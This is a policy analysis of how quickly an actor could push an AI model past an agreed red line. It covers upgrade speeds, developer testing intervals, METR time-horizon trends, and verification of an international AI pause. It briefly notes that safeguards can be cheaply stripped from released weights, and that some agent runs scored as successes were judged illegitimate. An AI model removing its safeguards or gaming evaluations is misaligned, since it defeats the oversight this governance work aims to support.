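*DeepSeek-R1 Incentivizes Reasoning in LLMs* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, improved its model without using a stronger one. The company let the model attempt problems with checkable answers and reinforced the attempts that succeeded. On the same competition, the model's success rate rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Taking the most common answer from many attempts raised it to about 87 percent. The training took just over eight days (198 hours) on 512 chips of roughly the H100's speed. Together with a second round that produced the released model, it cost about $294,000, roughly 5 percent of the cost of training the original model.

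MIRI's draft would limit post-training to 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, and DeepSeek's 198-hour run was close to that limit. At 40 percent chip utilization, the run would total about 1.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, which is over the limit. But this kind of training spends much of its time generating answers, which uses chips less efficiently, and at 10 percent utilization the total would be 3.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, well under the limit. A cluster of 16 chips would need almost nine months to do the same work, and a model of this size probably would not fit in the cluster's memory.

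The measured upgrades compare as follows:

| Upgrade | Gain | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Better scaffold (Zhang and colleagues) | 20% to 50% of software problems solved | About 2 weeks, $22,000 |
| Ten times as many tokens (UK AI Security Institute) | Results up to 59% better | No preparation, ten times the running cost |
| Training on worked solutions (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 8 to 15 of 30 mathematics problems solved | 26 minutes on 16 chips |
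| Training on checkable problems (Guo and colleagues) | About 16% to more than 70% on the same competition | 8 days on 512 chips |

These times are probably a better guide to future upgrades than the gains are. DeepSeek's model had received little training of this kind before, whereas a model at a warning threshold today would already have had a lot, so repeating the method would improve it less. The large gains also come from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer, and a red line might concern abilities that are harder to check. However, the times cover only the successful run, not the research that led to it.

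Researchers have repeatedly found that anyone with a model's weights can cheaply remove its safeguards, so inspectors also need to know what the model can do without them.

### How developers set margins between tests

AI developers have faced a smaller version of this problem in their own safety policies, because a model might cross a critical level between two tests.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, set its testing interval and safety buffer in terms of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. Anthropic would test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold, and would aim for a sixfold buffer so that training could safely continue during the tests. In nuclear safeguards terms, the fourfold step was the interval between checks, and the remaining factor of 1.5 (six divided by four) was the time for evaluation.

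How long this lasts depends on the rate of progress. Suppose that each year developers use four times as much computation and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Anthropic would then test about every 6.7 months, and the extra factor of 1.5 would give it two months to evaluate the results. If algorithms instead improved tenfold a year, the interval would shrink to 4.5 months and the evaluation time to less than six weeks.

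Effective compute does not capture better tools or extra training that takes little compute, so Anthropic added a second rule based on the calendar. At first it planned to test for such improvements every three months. In October 2024 it extended this to six months, saying the shorter interval had led to rushed and lower-quality testing. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 kept both the fourfold step and the six months. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, also used both kinds of rule, aiming to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model.

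Both calendar rules allow much more time than the upgrades in the table took. Cochran made a similar complaint about the IAEA's one-month goal for metal. The gap matters less when a developer tests its own models, because it knows when it has changed one and can test again, whereas an outside inspector may not know about the change.

Both companies have since moved away from these fixed numbers. Google DeepMind switched to its alert threshold, and reserved the right to test more often or move the threshold if progress made its safety buffer inadequate. Google DeepMind (2025) also applies safety measures before a model reaches a critical level. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, added another set of levels, called Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, supports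 the new levels but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgment, with little external accountability.

Anthropic reorganised its policy around Risk Reports, and in February 2026 it committed to publishing them every three to six months. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, also provides for external review of the reports. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the reports as valuable for transparency but notes that they still depend largely on what the company reports about itself.

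One of Anthropic's current thresholds is based on the rate of progress, not the level of capability. According to Cotra's paraphrase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), a model meets the threshold when capabilities are improving twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the reason. Anthropic stated in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Such a threshold helps in setting a buffer, because the buffer's width in months depends on the rate of progress.

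METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that nine developers' policies include provisions on how often to test, but only seven address elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full abilities. A rule about frequency is much less useful without one about elicitation, because weak tests will keep missing the same ability, however often they are run.

The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. It lets developers choose the testing interval, but they must define trigger points for lighter tests, for example based on time, training computation or computation at use. Developers must normally update the report on their most capable models at least every six months. They must also include a safety margin that reflects the uncertainty of their tests. The code suggests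 at least 20 working days as adequate time for evaluating most of the serious risks.

The code also asks developers to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level they have reached so far. This is close to an AI conversion time, but it describes the developer's own plans rather than the shortest time in which anyone could exceed that level.

### An estimate from the trend

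If no known upgrade would reach the red line, the time depends on research, and past progress may be the best guide to how long that takes. The most widely used measure of that progress is METR's time horizon. METR gives AI agents over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, measured in the expert's time, at which METR predicts that an agent will succeed half the time. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a five-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for five hours.

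Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially. If they double at a constant rate, then

time = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(red line ÷ warning level)

Suppose an agreement puts the warning threshold at a time horizon of 5 hours and the red line at 50 hours. Crossing that tenfold gap takes 3.32 doublings, or about 13 months if the time horizon doubles every four months and about 10 months if it doubles every three.

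METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of 130.8 days for models released since 2023, using an expanded set of tasks. The older set had given 165.3 days. The result also depends heavily on the starting date, since including all models since 2019 gives 196.5 days. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR's fit as of October 2026 gave a doubling time of about 129 days, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 104 to 158.

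Other estimates are similar. In April 2026, two forecasters at the AI Futures Project lowered theirs from 5.5 months, one to 4 months and the other to 4.5. PulseAugur's *Frontier models double reliability every 4.7 months, pushing benchmark limits* quotes a February 2026 estimate of 4.7 months for cybersecurity tasks at 80 percent reliability.

| Doubling time | Source | Time to cross a tenfold gap |
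|---|---|---|
| 196.5 days | METR, all models since 2019 | 21 months |
| 165.3 days | METR, older tasks, since 2023 | 18 months |
| 129 days (104–158) | METR's October 2026 fit, as given by Metavert | 14 months (11–17) |
| 4–4.5 months | AI Futures Project | 13–15 months |
| 4.7 months | Cybersecurity estimate quoted by PulseAugur | 16 months |

Fourteen months is therefore a reasonable central estimate, but these estimates change quickly. The cybersecurity figure is about half the same team's estimate from three months earlier. For a tenfold gap, that revision cut the expected time from more than two and a half years to less than a year and a half.

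The same arithmetic can test the margins in developers' policies. At a doubling time of 129 days, time horizons grow 2.7-fold in six months. A developer that updated its assessment only every six months and took four weeks to evaluate the results would need a margin of at least 3.1-fold. If progress were twice as fast, the developer would need a margin of almost tenfold.

### Why one developer may differ from the trend

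The trend connects the best models from several competing companies, each with its own staff, data and chips. A single secret project would usually have fewer resources than those companies combined, so it would probably take longer. It would also lack the growing supply of computation that has driven part of the trend.

But a determined developer might be faster. METR's trend uses model release dates, and companies normally start work on the next model before they release the current one. A developer with a warning-level model may already be some months into building its successor. It can also concentrate on the one ability it wants, while a commercial developer has to make a product that is good at many things.

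Some companies also progress faster than average. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined one from the inside. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), it found that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI now does part of the research. If time horizons grew faster by the same factor, the 14 months would become 7, or less than 5 at the upper end of the range. Outsiders cannot properly check the finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

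It is unclear whether the field as a whole has sped up. IFP, an American think tank, points out that Anthropic's own tests place its recent Mythos models on a new, steeper trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests showed no recent acceleration as of August 2026. Both results could be right if Anthropic has pulled ahead on the abilities it measures. The faster trend matters more to an inspectorate, because it takes only one developer to cross the red line.

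A developer behind the frontier has a different advantage because it can copy methods others have already tested. Scher and colleagues estimate that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone, and that the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years if China paused too. These estimates are rough, but unlike the general trend, they describe individual actors.

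### Sudden jumps and weak tests

Progress can also come in larger steps than a smooth trend suggests. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that the longest 50 percent time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. By early March, she already considered her prediction much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.6 had come out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. A doubling time of 129 days would have implied about seven and a half hours over that interval.

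In the example with thresholds at 5 and 50 hours, this one release would have used up more than five months of the 14-month buffer in two and a half months. The uncertainty is more worrying than the jump, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the new model ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Inspectors could not have ruled out that the model had already passed the red line, or shown that it was far past the warning threshold.

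The interval is so wide because METR has few tasks that the best models cannot do. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Of the 31 long tasks in the expanded set, METR had measured human completion times for only five and estimated the rest. According to Metavert, reviewers also judged at least 16 percent of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours to be illegitimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) concluded that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

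The doubling time seems to be more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's analysis but treated the human completion times as uncertain. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have recruited stronger experts for the harder tasks, and this possible bias, which has not been tested, could change the doubling time as well.

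An error that affects the warning threshold and the red line equally cancels out, because the formula uses only their ratio, unless negotiators choose the red line by asking when AI becomes dangerous in the real world. A 2.3-fold error would then amount to about five months at the current doubling time, more than a third of the time a tenfold buffer provides.

The formula also assumes that every doubling is equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this with 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with each doubling of task length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The assumption may still hold fairly well for a buffer between 5 and 50 hours, if the steady relationship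 continues that far. But a trend that includes progress between 2 and 30 minutes may overstate how fast models will advance on longer tasks.

Naam (2026) objects more broadly, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, that data from OpenAI and Google suggest AI handles much shorter tasks in the companies' real research than in tests. At 80 percent reliability, horizons estimated with METR's method are 33 times as long as those inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those inside Google. At a doubling time of 129 days, horizons take about 21 months to grow by a factor of 33. Naam adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the trend predicts.

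One weakness of the comparison is that Naam converts scores from another capability index into METR's units instead of using horizons that METR measured. Still, it agrees with METR's observation that agents do worse on messy tasks than on its clean, well-specified ones. If Naam is right, a red line based on test tasks would take effect long before AI could do the same work in practice. The agreement would then be more restrictive than necessary, which is safer than being too permissive but would place a heavy burden on developers.

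### A table of AI conversion times

The estimates so far are enough for a rough equivalent of the IAEA's table. Like the IAEA's, it sorts cases by what the actor already has and assumes a capable actor that has finished its preparations. Every row except the second assumes that the actor knows a method that will work. The training rows assume a cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40 percent utilization.

| Starting position | Time to pass the red line | Basis |
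|---|---|---|
| Warning-level weights and running chips, known method | 1–4 weeks | Guessed from measured upgrades |
| The same, but no known method | 5–14 months for a tenfold gap | Calculated from the trend |
| Running chips, but no weights | 10 days–11 months | Training time calculated, upgrade time guessed |
| Chips, but no data centre | 4–18 months | As above, plus measured construction times |
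| No chips | 1–3 years | Guessed |

The first row is based on the scaffold search, which took two weeks, and DeepSeek's training run, which took eight days. None of the measured upgrades took a model past an agreed red line, so the range is a guess about how long such an upgrade would take. If the original test used too little computation, running the model with more could bring the time close to zero.

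The second row starts from the October 2026 doubling time of 129 days and allows for a developer up to three times as fast. A breakthrough could shorten the doubling time further.

The range in the third row is wide mainly because it depends on the choice of red line. Training with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would take about three days, and training with 10<sup>26</sup> would take 292 days. In either case, upgrading would then take one to four weeks. The fourth row adds the four months that xAI needed for its fastest data centre, or the almost eight months before Colossus 2 had its first chips running. An actor with only about 1,000 chips could put them in an existing building, so the third row would apply.

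The last row is the least certain. It assumes that the actor can buy chips but cannot rent them, because renting would move the actor to the third row within days. If nobody would sell the actor chips and it had to build its own chip factories, it might need a decade or more.

An actor can also change rows quickly. A developer with chips needs only a copy of the weights to move from the third row to the first, whereas a state needs a reprocessing plant and at least several weeks to turn spent fuel into separated plutonium. If a company publishes the weights of a warning-level model, everyone with enough chips moves to the first row that day. An agreement that relied on the longer times would therefore have to protect warning-level weights against theft and prohibit their publication.

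## The response window for AI agreements

AI conversion may leave little time for checking, evaluation and response. A developer with warning-level weights and running chips might need only 1 to 4 weeks for conversion if it knows a method that works, and 5 to 14 months if it does not. Governments can try to react faster, or they can lengthen the conversion time by permitting less.

### Setting the permitted level by time

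One proposal for an AI pause, from September 2026, borrows the design of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. Governments would permit a model only if a skilled, well-funded team starting from it would still need two to three years to build a dangerous one, such as an AI that can improve itself without human help. If a better algorithm became public, they would lower the limit on model capability or on the number of chips anyone may own. Suppose the chip limit is 10,000 and somebody publishes a method that halves the computation needed to train a dangerous model. Cutting the limit to 5,000 would restore the old training time.

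The main argument for measuring the margin in time is that capable models help researchers build their successors. Getting from 80 to 100 percent of the way to a dangerous level would then take less time than getting from 60 to 80 percent, and a harmless model might still be too close to that level to permit. By contrast, partially enriching uranium reduces the remaining work but does not make the centrifuges run faster.

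Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers a way to see how strong this effect could be. The paper models the period from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that this takes 18 months at full speed, and that with the same computing power research is ten times as fast at the end as at the start. On a capability index from 0 to 1, Gan's equations give these times to the end of the period:

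| Permitted level | Time left at full speed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 18 months |
| 0.2 | 8.3 months |
| 0.4 | 4.2 months |
| 0.6 | 2.0 months |
| 0.8 | 0.7 months |

At a permitted level of 0.4, less than halfway up the index, less than a quarter of the time remains. Some of the acceleration comes from the growing supply of chips, which Gan also assumes, and the tenfold speed-up is a guess. But the direction of the effect fits METR's assessment that AI has probably sped up research at Anthropic.

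### Is a margin of two to three years achievable?

The target of two to three years includes an allowance for error. If governments need about a year to react, and the actual time might be one year when the estimate is three, they should aim for three. An allowance this large seems reasonable, since METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic alone runs from 1.3 to 3 times. The one-year reaction time is less well supported. It matches the breakout time that American officials wanted for Iran, but nobody has derived it from the steps an AI response would involve.

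Reaching the target by deleting models would be hard. The proposal rests on an estimate that, in September 2026, fully automated AI research was one to two years away and the best models with public weights were six to eight months behind the frontier. Governments cannot recall public weights, so the most they could do is delete every model more capable than those. That would put the dangerous level 18 to 32 months away, which meets the two-year target only if the more optimistic estimates are right. This range also overstates the gain, because catching up is usually faster than leading.

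METR's time horizons lead to a similar result. If the horizon doubles every 129 days, it grows about 50-fold in two years and 360-fold in three. With a red line at 50 hours, the permitted level would have to be about one hour for a two-year margin and about eight minutes for a three-year margin. The best models of early 2026 were already at about 12 hours. If progress were twice as fast, a two-year margin would require a permitted level of about 70 seconds.

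An agreement could hardly create such a margin without also slowing research. In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of the compute used, so four times as much compute only doubles the speed. The same relationship makes restrictions less effective, and governments would have to cut research compute to a ninth of its original level to stretch a conversion time from 10 months to 30.

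Deleting models is also difficult to verify. A government could secretly keep a copy of the weights on a few storage devices and remain just as close to the dangerous level. Chips are harder to hide, so lowering the limit on chips is probably the more dependable way to restore a lost margin.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

Gan wrote the paper partly to test the plan in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends delaying superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Each government would need enough time to react if the other secretly continued.

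Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. It works as follows:

1. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader. What it learns from the leader closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month, so this source of progress fades as the gap narrows.
2. If the leader stops, the follower therefore needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag.
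3. During the pause, both countries keep installing chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, which doubles the potential speed of research every year.
4. A secret programme that starts later has more compute and catches up sooner. It needs 8.61 months if it starts one year into the pause, and 5.74 months if it starts after two.

In a simplified version with constant research speed, the catch-up time is

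T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ

where δ is the share of the gap that learning from the leader closes each month, and u is the ratio of the progress the follower gets from the leader to the progress it makes by itself. If u is 4 and δ is 0.134, the follower catches up in 12 months. A follower that did all its own research at the same initial speed would need only six, because its progress would not fade.

The two countries' capabilities do not change during the pause, so tests of their models would not show that the window is shrinking. Inspectors would also have to track the supply of chips.

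### How much detection is enough?

Gan then asks whether the two governments would choose to keep the agreement. Each country gets a value of 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if they race openly. A country that secretly advances gets 3.2 if its rival does not respond.

Suppose a cheating government expects its rival to discover the programme in time with probability p. Discovery leads to a race, so cheating is worth 1.0 × p + 3.2 × (1 − p) on average. This is no better than complying if p is at least 0.7 ÷ 2.2, or about 32 percent. In the model, detection can therefore deter cheating even when it is far from certain.

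How much monitoring this takes depends on the window. If inspectors would discover a secret programme at random, at an average rate of m findings per month, the chance that they do so within w months is

1 − e<sup>−mw</sup>

For a 32 percent chance, m × w must be about 0.383. Gan also sets a limit on what governments will pay for monitoring. Each country values cooperation at 1.5 more than a race, and monitoring at a rate of one finding per month would cost 27, so neither will accept a rate above 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056. At that rate, the window must be at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or 6.89 months using unrounded figures. The follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the gain from cooperation.

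The same formula shows what a stricter standard would take:

| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Findings per month to deter cheating | Findings per month for 90% detection | Chance of detection at the most they would pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 0.19 | 49% |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.044 | 0.27 | 38% |
| 18.9 | 6.89 months | 0.056 | 0.33 | 32% |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.40 | 27% |

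Even at the start, 90 percent detection within 12 months would need about 0.19 findings per month, three and a half times the rate the governments would pay for. Monitoring costs would have to fall by about 70 percent before they would pay for that rate.

The right standard depends on what a successful violation would do. At the deterrence threshold, a government that cheats anyway has a 68 percent chance of catching up before anyone finds out. That risk may be acceptable if the damage is a temporary loss of position and governments weigh the odds as rationally as Gan assumes. The threshold seems far too low if the secret project might build a superintelligence that nobody can control, because one miscalculation would be enough to cause a disaster. For nuclear material, SAGSI wanted at least a 90 percent chance of detection.

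### The dates depend on assumed inputs

Gan chose most of the inputs for illustration and writes that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and strategic control. The lag and the catch-up time come from a worked example, not from measurements. Month 18.9 is therefore not a forecast of how long an agreement would last, and it changes considerably with the assumptions:

| Change from the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
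|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower gets 41% of its initial progress from the leader, not 81% | 2.5 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader and learns nothing from it | Never holds |
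| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The most important unknown may be how much the follower relies on the leader. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, close to the lag Gan assumes. An outsider can measure a lag much more easily than its cause. If the follower keeps pace mainly through its own research, a six-month lag gives the leader about six months of warning, which is below Gan's minimum from the first day. If the follower relies on the leader for most of its progress, the same lag gives a year of warning.

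With equal compute and no learning from the leader, a follower six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the minimum window to 3.45 months, making an agreement possible even then. But by Gan's formula, the window would shrink to 3.45 months after about five months.

Gan assumes that installed compute, not chip sales, doubles every six months. The installed stock can grow quickly even when sales are flat. A country that owns 10 million chips and buys another 2.5 million every quarter doubles its stock in a year with no growth in sales. An estimate of sales growth therefore cannot confirm or refute Gan's assumption by itself.

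Slower compute growth would extend cooperation, but only to a degree. Gan considers two equally capable countries, where a secret programme must gain as much ground as the first 12 months of full-speed development would cover. In this case, cooperation holds until month 12.4. If compute doubled every nine months instead of every six, the same formula would give about month 17.

The response window also depends on who can use the new chips. Scher and colleagues propose to track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. If that worked, a hidden project would have only the chips it started with, and its catch-up time would not fall as Gan calculates. But a government could still openly leave the agreement and take over the data centres on its territory. If a pause lets the chip supply grow, this kind of open breakout becomes faster over time.

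Gan's window also differs from the AI conversion time because it ends when the follower overtakes the leader, not when somebody crosses a red line. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level first if it resumes on schedule after 36 months. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is useful. Under an agreement with a red line, crossing it is the harm, whoever is ahead afterwards. If both countries pause just below the red line, the leader needs hardly any time to cross it, so they have to pause well below it.

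### Finding a hidden project

Inspectors can monitor declared sites continuously, but secret sites are a harder problem. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a power meter outside a monitored data centre. The meter detected most training runs in the simulations, but the researchers had no measurements from a real facility of this kind.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the enforcement of an AI agreement into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. They expect finding hidden chips to fail first as dangerous models come to need less computation. The other two tasks concern chips that inspectors already know about or can follow from a handful of factories, whereas a smaller data centre looks more and more like an ordinary building:

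| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, unusual for a building this small |
| 1,000 | About 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
| 100 | About 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Satellites can therefore find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if the owner does not try to hide them. This figure rests on one analysis, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better than a program built on public research. But Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can fully rule out a hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one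 with 100,000 would be difficult.

A site in that range could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP within months. MIRI's red line is much lower, and 1,000 chips could reach it in a month. Satellites would probably miss that few chips.

More efficient chips will make AI data centres harder to find. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. If satellites can find only sites above 10 megawatts, the computing power of the largest site they might miss would grow from about 10,000 H100-equivalents to more than 25,000 in two years. The paper recommends tracking chips instead of searching for buildings, partly because roughly 500 data centres worldwide already had enough power to house a cluster of several thousand chips.

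Sales records give a rough upper limit on how many chips might be hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. Missing records are not evidence of a secret project, and the million chips probably have many different owners. Still, a million is ten times the number of chips at the largest hidden site they consider.

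### The secret project in *AI 2040*

The background research for *AI 2040* estimates that if China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, and both governments acted competently, China could hide between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent confidence interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The scenario puts the world's stock at about 200 million H100-equivalents in early 2029, so China could hide between 200,000 and 2.8 million. One branch of the scenario follows a secret project with about 500,000.

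A project of that size could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in about six days. Yet in the scenario it takes more than a decade to do what the leading developers could have done in roughly a year, which some readers found hard to believe. It is this slow because it has enough compute for training but not for research. About half of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents would be used for AI research, 200 times as many as the secret project has. By Gan's square-root rule, the project would work at about 7 percent of full speed and need 14 years to make one year's progress.

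This calculation suggests that a hidden project large enough to take seriously can still be too small to win quickly. Its weak point is that the scenario makes AI research public so that governments can check it, which lets the secret project read the results too. The plan therefore restricts new algorithms and lets capabilities grow mainly through more compute, which a secret project cannot copy. But this brings back the problem in Gan's model, because a large stock of chips would be ready for anyone who abandoned the agreement.

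Dismantling the chips would reverse the trade-off. In a world with 200 million H100-equivalents, a secret project with 100,000 has a negligible share. If everyone else had given up their chips, the same project would have the largest AI cluster in the world. It would be no faster in absolute terms, so dismantling looks better for an agreement meant mainly to keep everyone below a red line, and worse for one meant to preserve the balance between rivals.

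Detection would probably be slow in either case. If governments paid for the most monitoring that Gan's example allows, they would wait 18 months on average for a finding. A secret project that already had warning-level weights, enough chips and a working method would need only weeks to cross the red line. Without such a method, the project might still cross the line before a finding, although its lack of research compute could slow it considerably.

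### Who would decide, and what could they stop?

In Scher and colleagues' draft, an Executive Council would govern the agreement. Its first members would be the United States and China, and other states with significant power over AI development might join later. Scher and colleagues want to keep the council small so that it can change the rules quickly. Their concern about speed is justified, because the IAEA's 35-member Board was slow to report Iran to the Security Council.

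A two-member council should work reasonably well against a third country if both governments want to stop it. The council would probably deadlock if one of its members were the violator, for the same reason that the Security Council seldom acts against a permanent member. The agreement would then depend on what the other government could do alone.

The available responses differ greatly in speed:

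- At a monitored data centre, the operator can cut the power to all the chips from a single point, and inspectors can check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten regard a complete shutdown as the last resort if other controls leave doubts.
- Governments can stop deliveries of new chips and of the equipment to make them. Few companies can replace these supplies, but the measure does not affect chips that a violator already has.
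- Sanctions and visa bans raise the cost of a violation, usually over months or years.
- If these fail, Scher and colleagues would have members disrupt the project. Possible means range from covert interference with a training run to physical damage to the data centre.

Only a shutdown and direct disruption are fast enough for a conversion time of a few weeks, and both require knowing where the chips are. Disruption may also end cooperation with inspectors, as the attacks on Iran did.

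It would be safer to let inspectors order a short pause as soon as they see an unexplained run, and investigate while the chips are idle, than to make them finish their evaluation before anyone can act. The European Union's code of practice suggests 20 working days for evaluation, about as long as the slowest upgrade with a known method takes, so the developer might finish the upgrade before the inspectors finish evaluating it. The developer would lose some computing time in a false alarm, so the agreement might need to offer compensation to keep operators from resisting every pause.

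In Gan's model, a compliant government responds to cheating by resuming development. It needs nobody's permission, which avoids a deadlock, but it has to be able to restart quickly. If restarting takes one month, cooperation lasts until month 14.8 instead of month 18.9. A country that scatters its research teams or dismantles its data centres during the pause therefore makes its threat to resume less effective.

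The threat to resume also has to be believable. Resuming leads to a race, and a government that considers a race almost suicidal might prefer to let its rival go ahead. With the payoffs in the main example, the leader would resume, because resuming is worth 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. When Gan instead uses the scenario's risks, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time, the leader would rather wait, so no amount of monitoring deters the follower. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous, and cooperation then holds from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

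This is a problem for a pause motivated by fear of extinction, because the more dangerous governments believe advanced AI to be, the more they gain from an agreement and the less credibly they can threaten to abandon it. They would need a response that stops the violator without starting a race, such as a shutdown that inspectors can carry out on site. Finke mentions proposals in which governments hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure and can halt development by withholding them, but plans for the pessimistic case in which nobody has such keys and the main penalty for a violation is damage to the violator's reputation.

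### Notice before withdrawal

A government can also leave the agreement openly. Most arms control treaties allow this after a period of notice, typically if the government declares that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Finke recommends the same rule for AI, with four months' notice. Other agreements compare as follows:

| Agreement | Notice |
|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Biological Weapons Convention, New START | 3 months |
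| Finke's recommendation for AI | 4 months |
| START (1991) | 6 months |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Paris Agreement | 12 months |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | 2 years |

A four-month notice period for withdrawal is fairly short. About 72 percent of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites had a longer one. A short period suits members who want to leave in time to stay ahead of a country outside the agreement.

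But a longer notice period would be better for the members who stay. An announcement takes no time to detect or evaluate, so they can use the whole period to respond. They also have the conversion time that follows, which may be only a few weeks. Four months' notice plus those few weeks would be enough time to prepare a restart or negotiate, but probably not enough for sanctions to change a government's mind.

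The notice period helps only if the departing country remains under inspection and keeps its chips within the limits until the last day. Even then, the country can use the time to collect data, hire researchers and plan its first training run. The agreement should also require a government that suspends its withdrawal to restart the full notice period if it later decides to leave. Otherwise it could leave at a day's notice, as North Korea claimed the right to do in 2003.

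Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of building frontier AI. Without the clause, a government could not cite the agreement's own rules to justify leaving. But some governments might then refuse to sign, and a determined government could still break the agreement without notice.

If an agreement has a fixed end date, members can also exit by letting it lapse. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that members can then extend by two years. During the five years, a new organisation would work out when it would be safe to relax the limits. Developers who expect the agreement to lapse would spend the last months preparing to race, largely by legal means. But a known end date also makes late cheating less attractive. In Gan's 36-month pause, a secret programme that starts after month 31.8 cannot catch up before the leader resumes.
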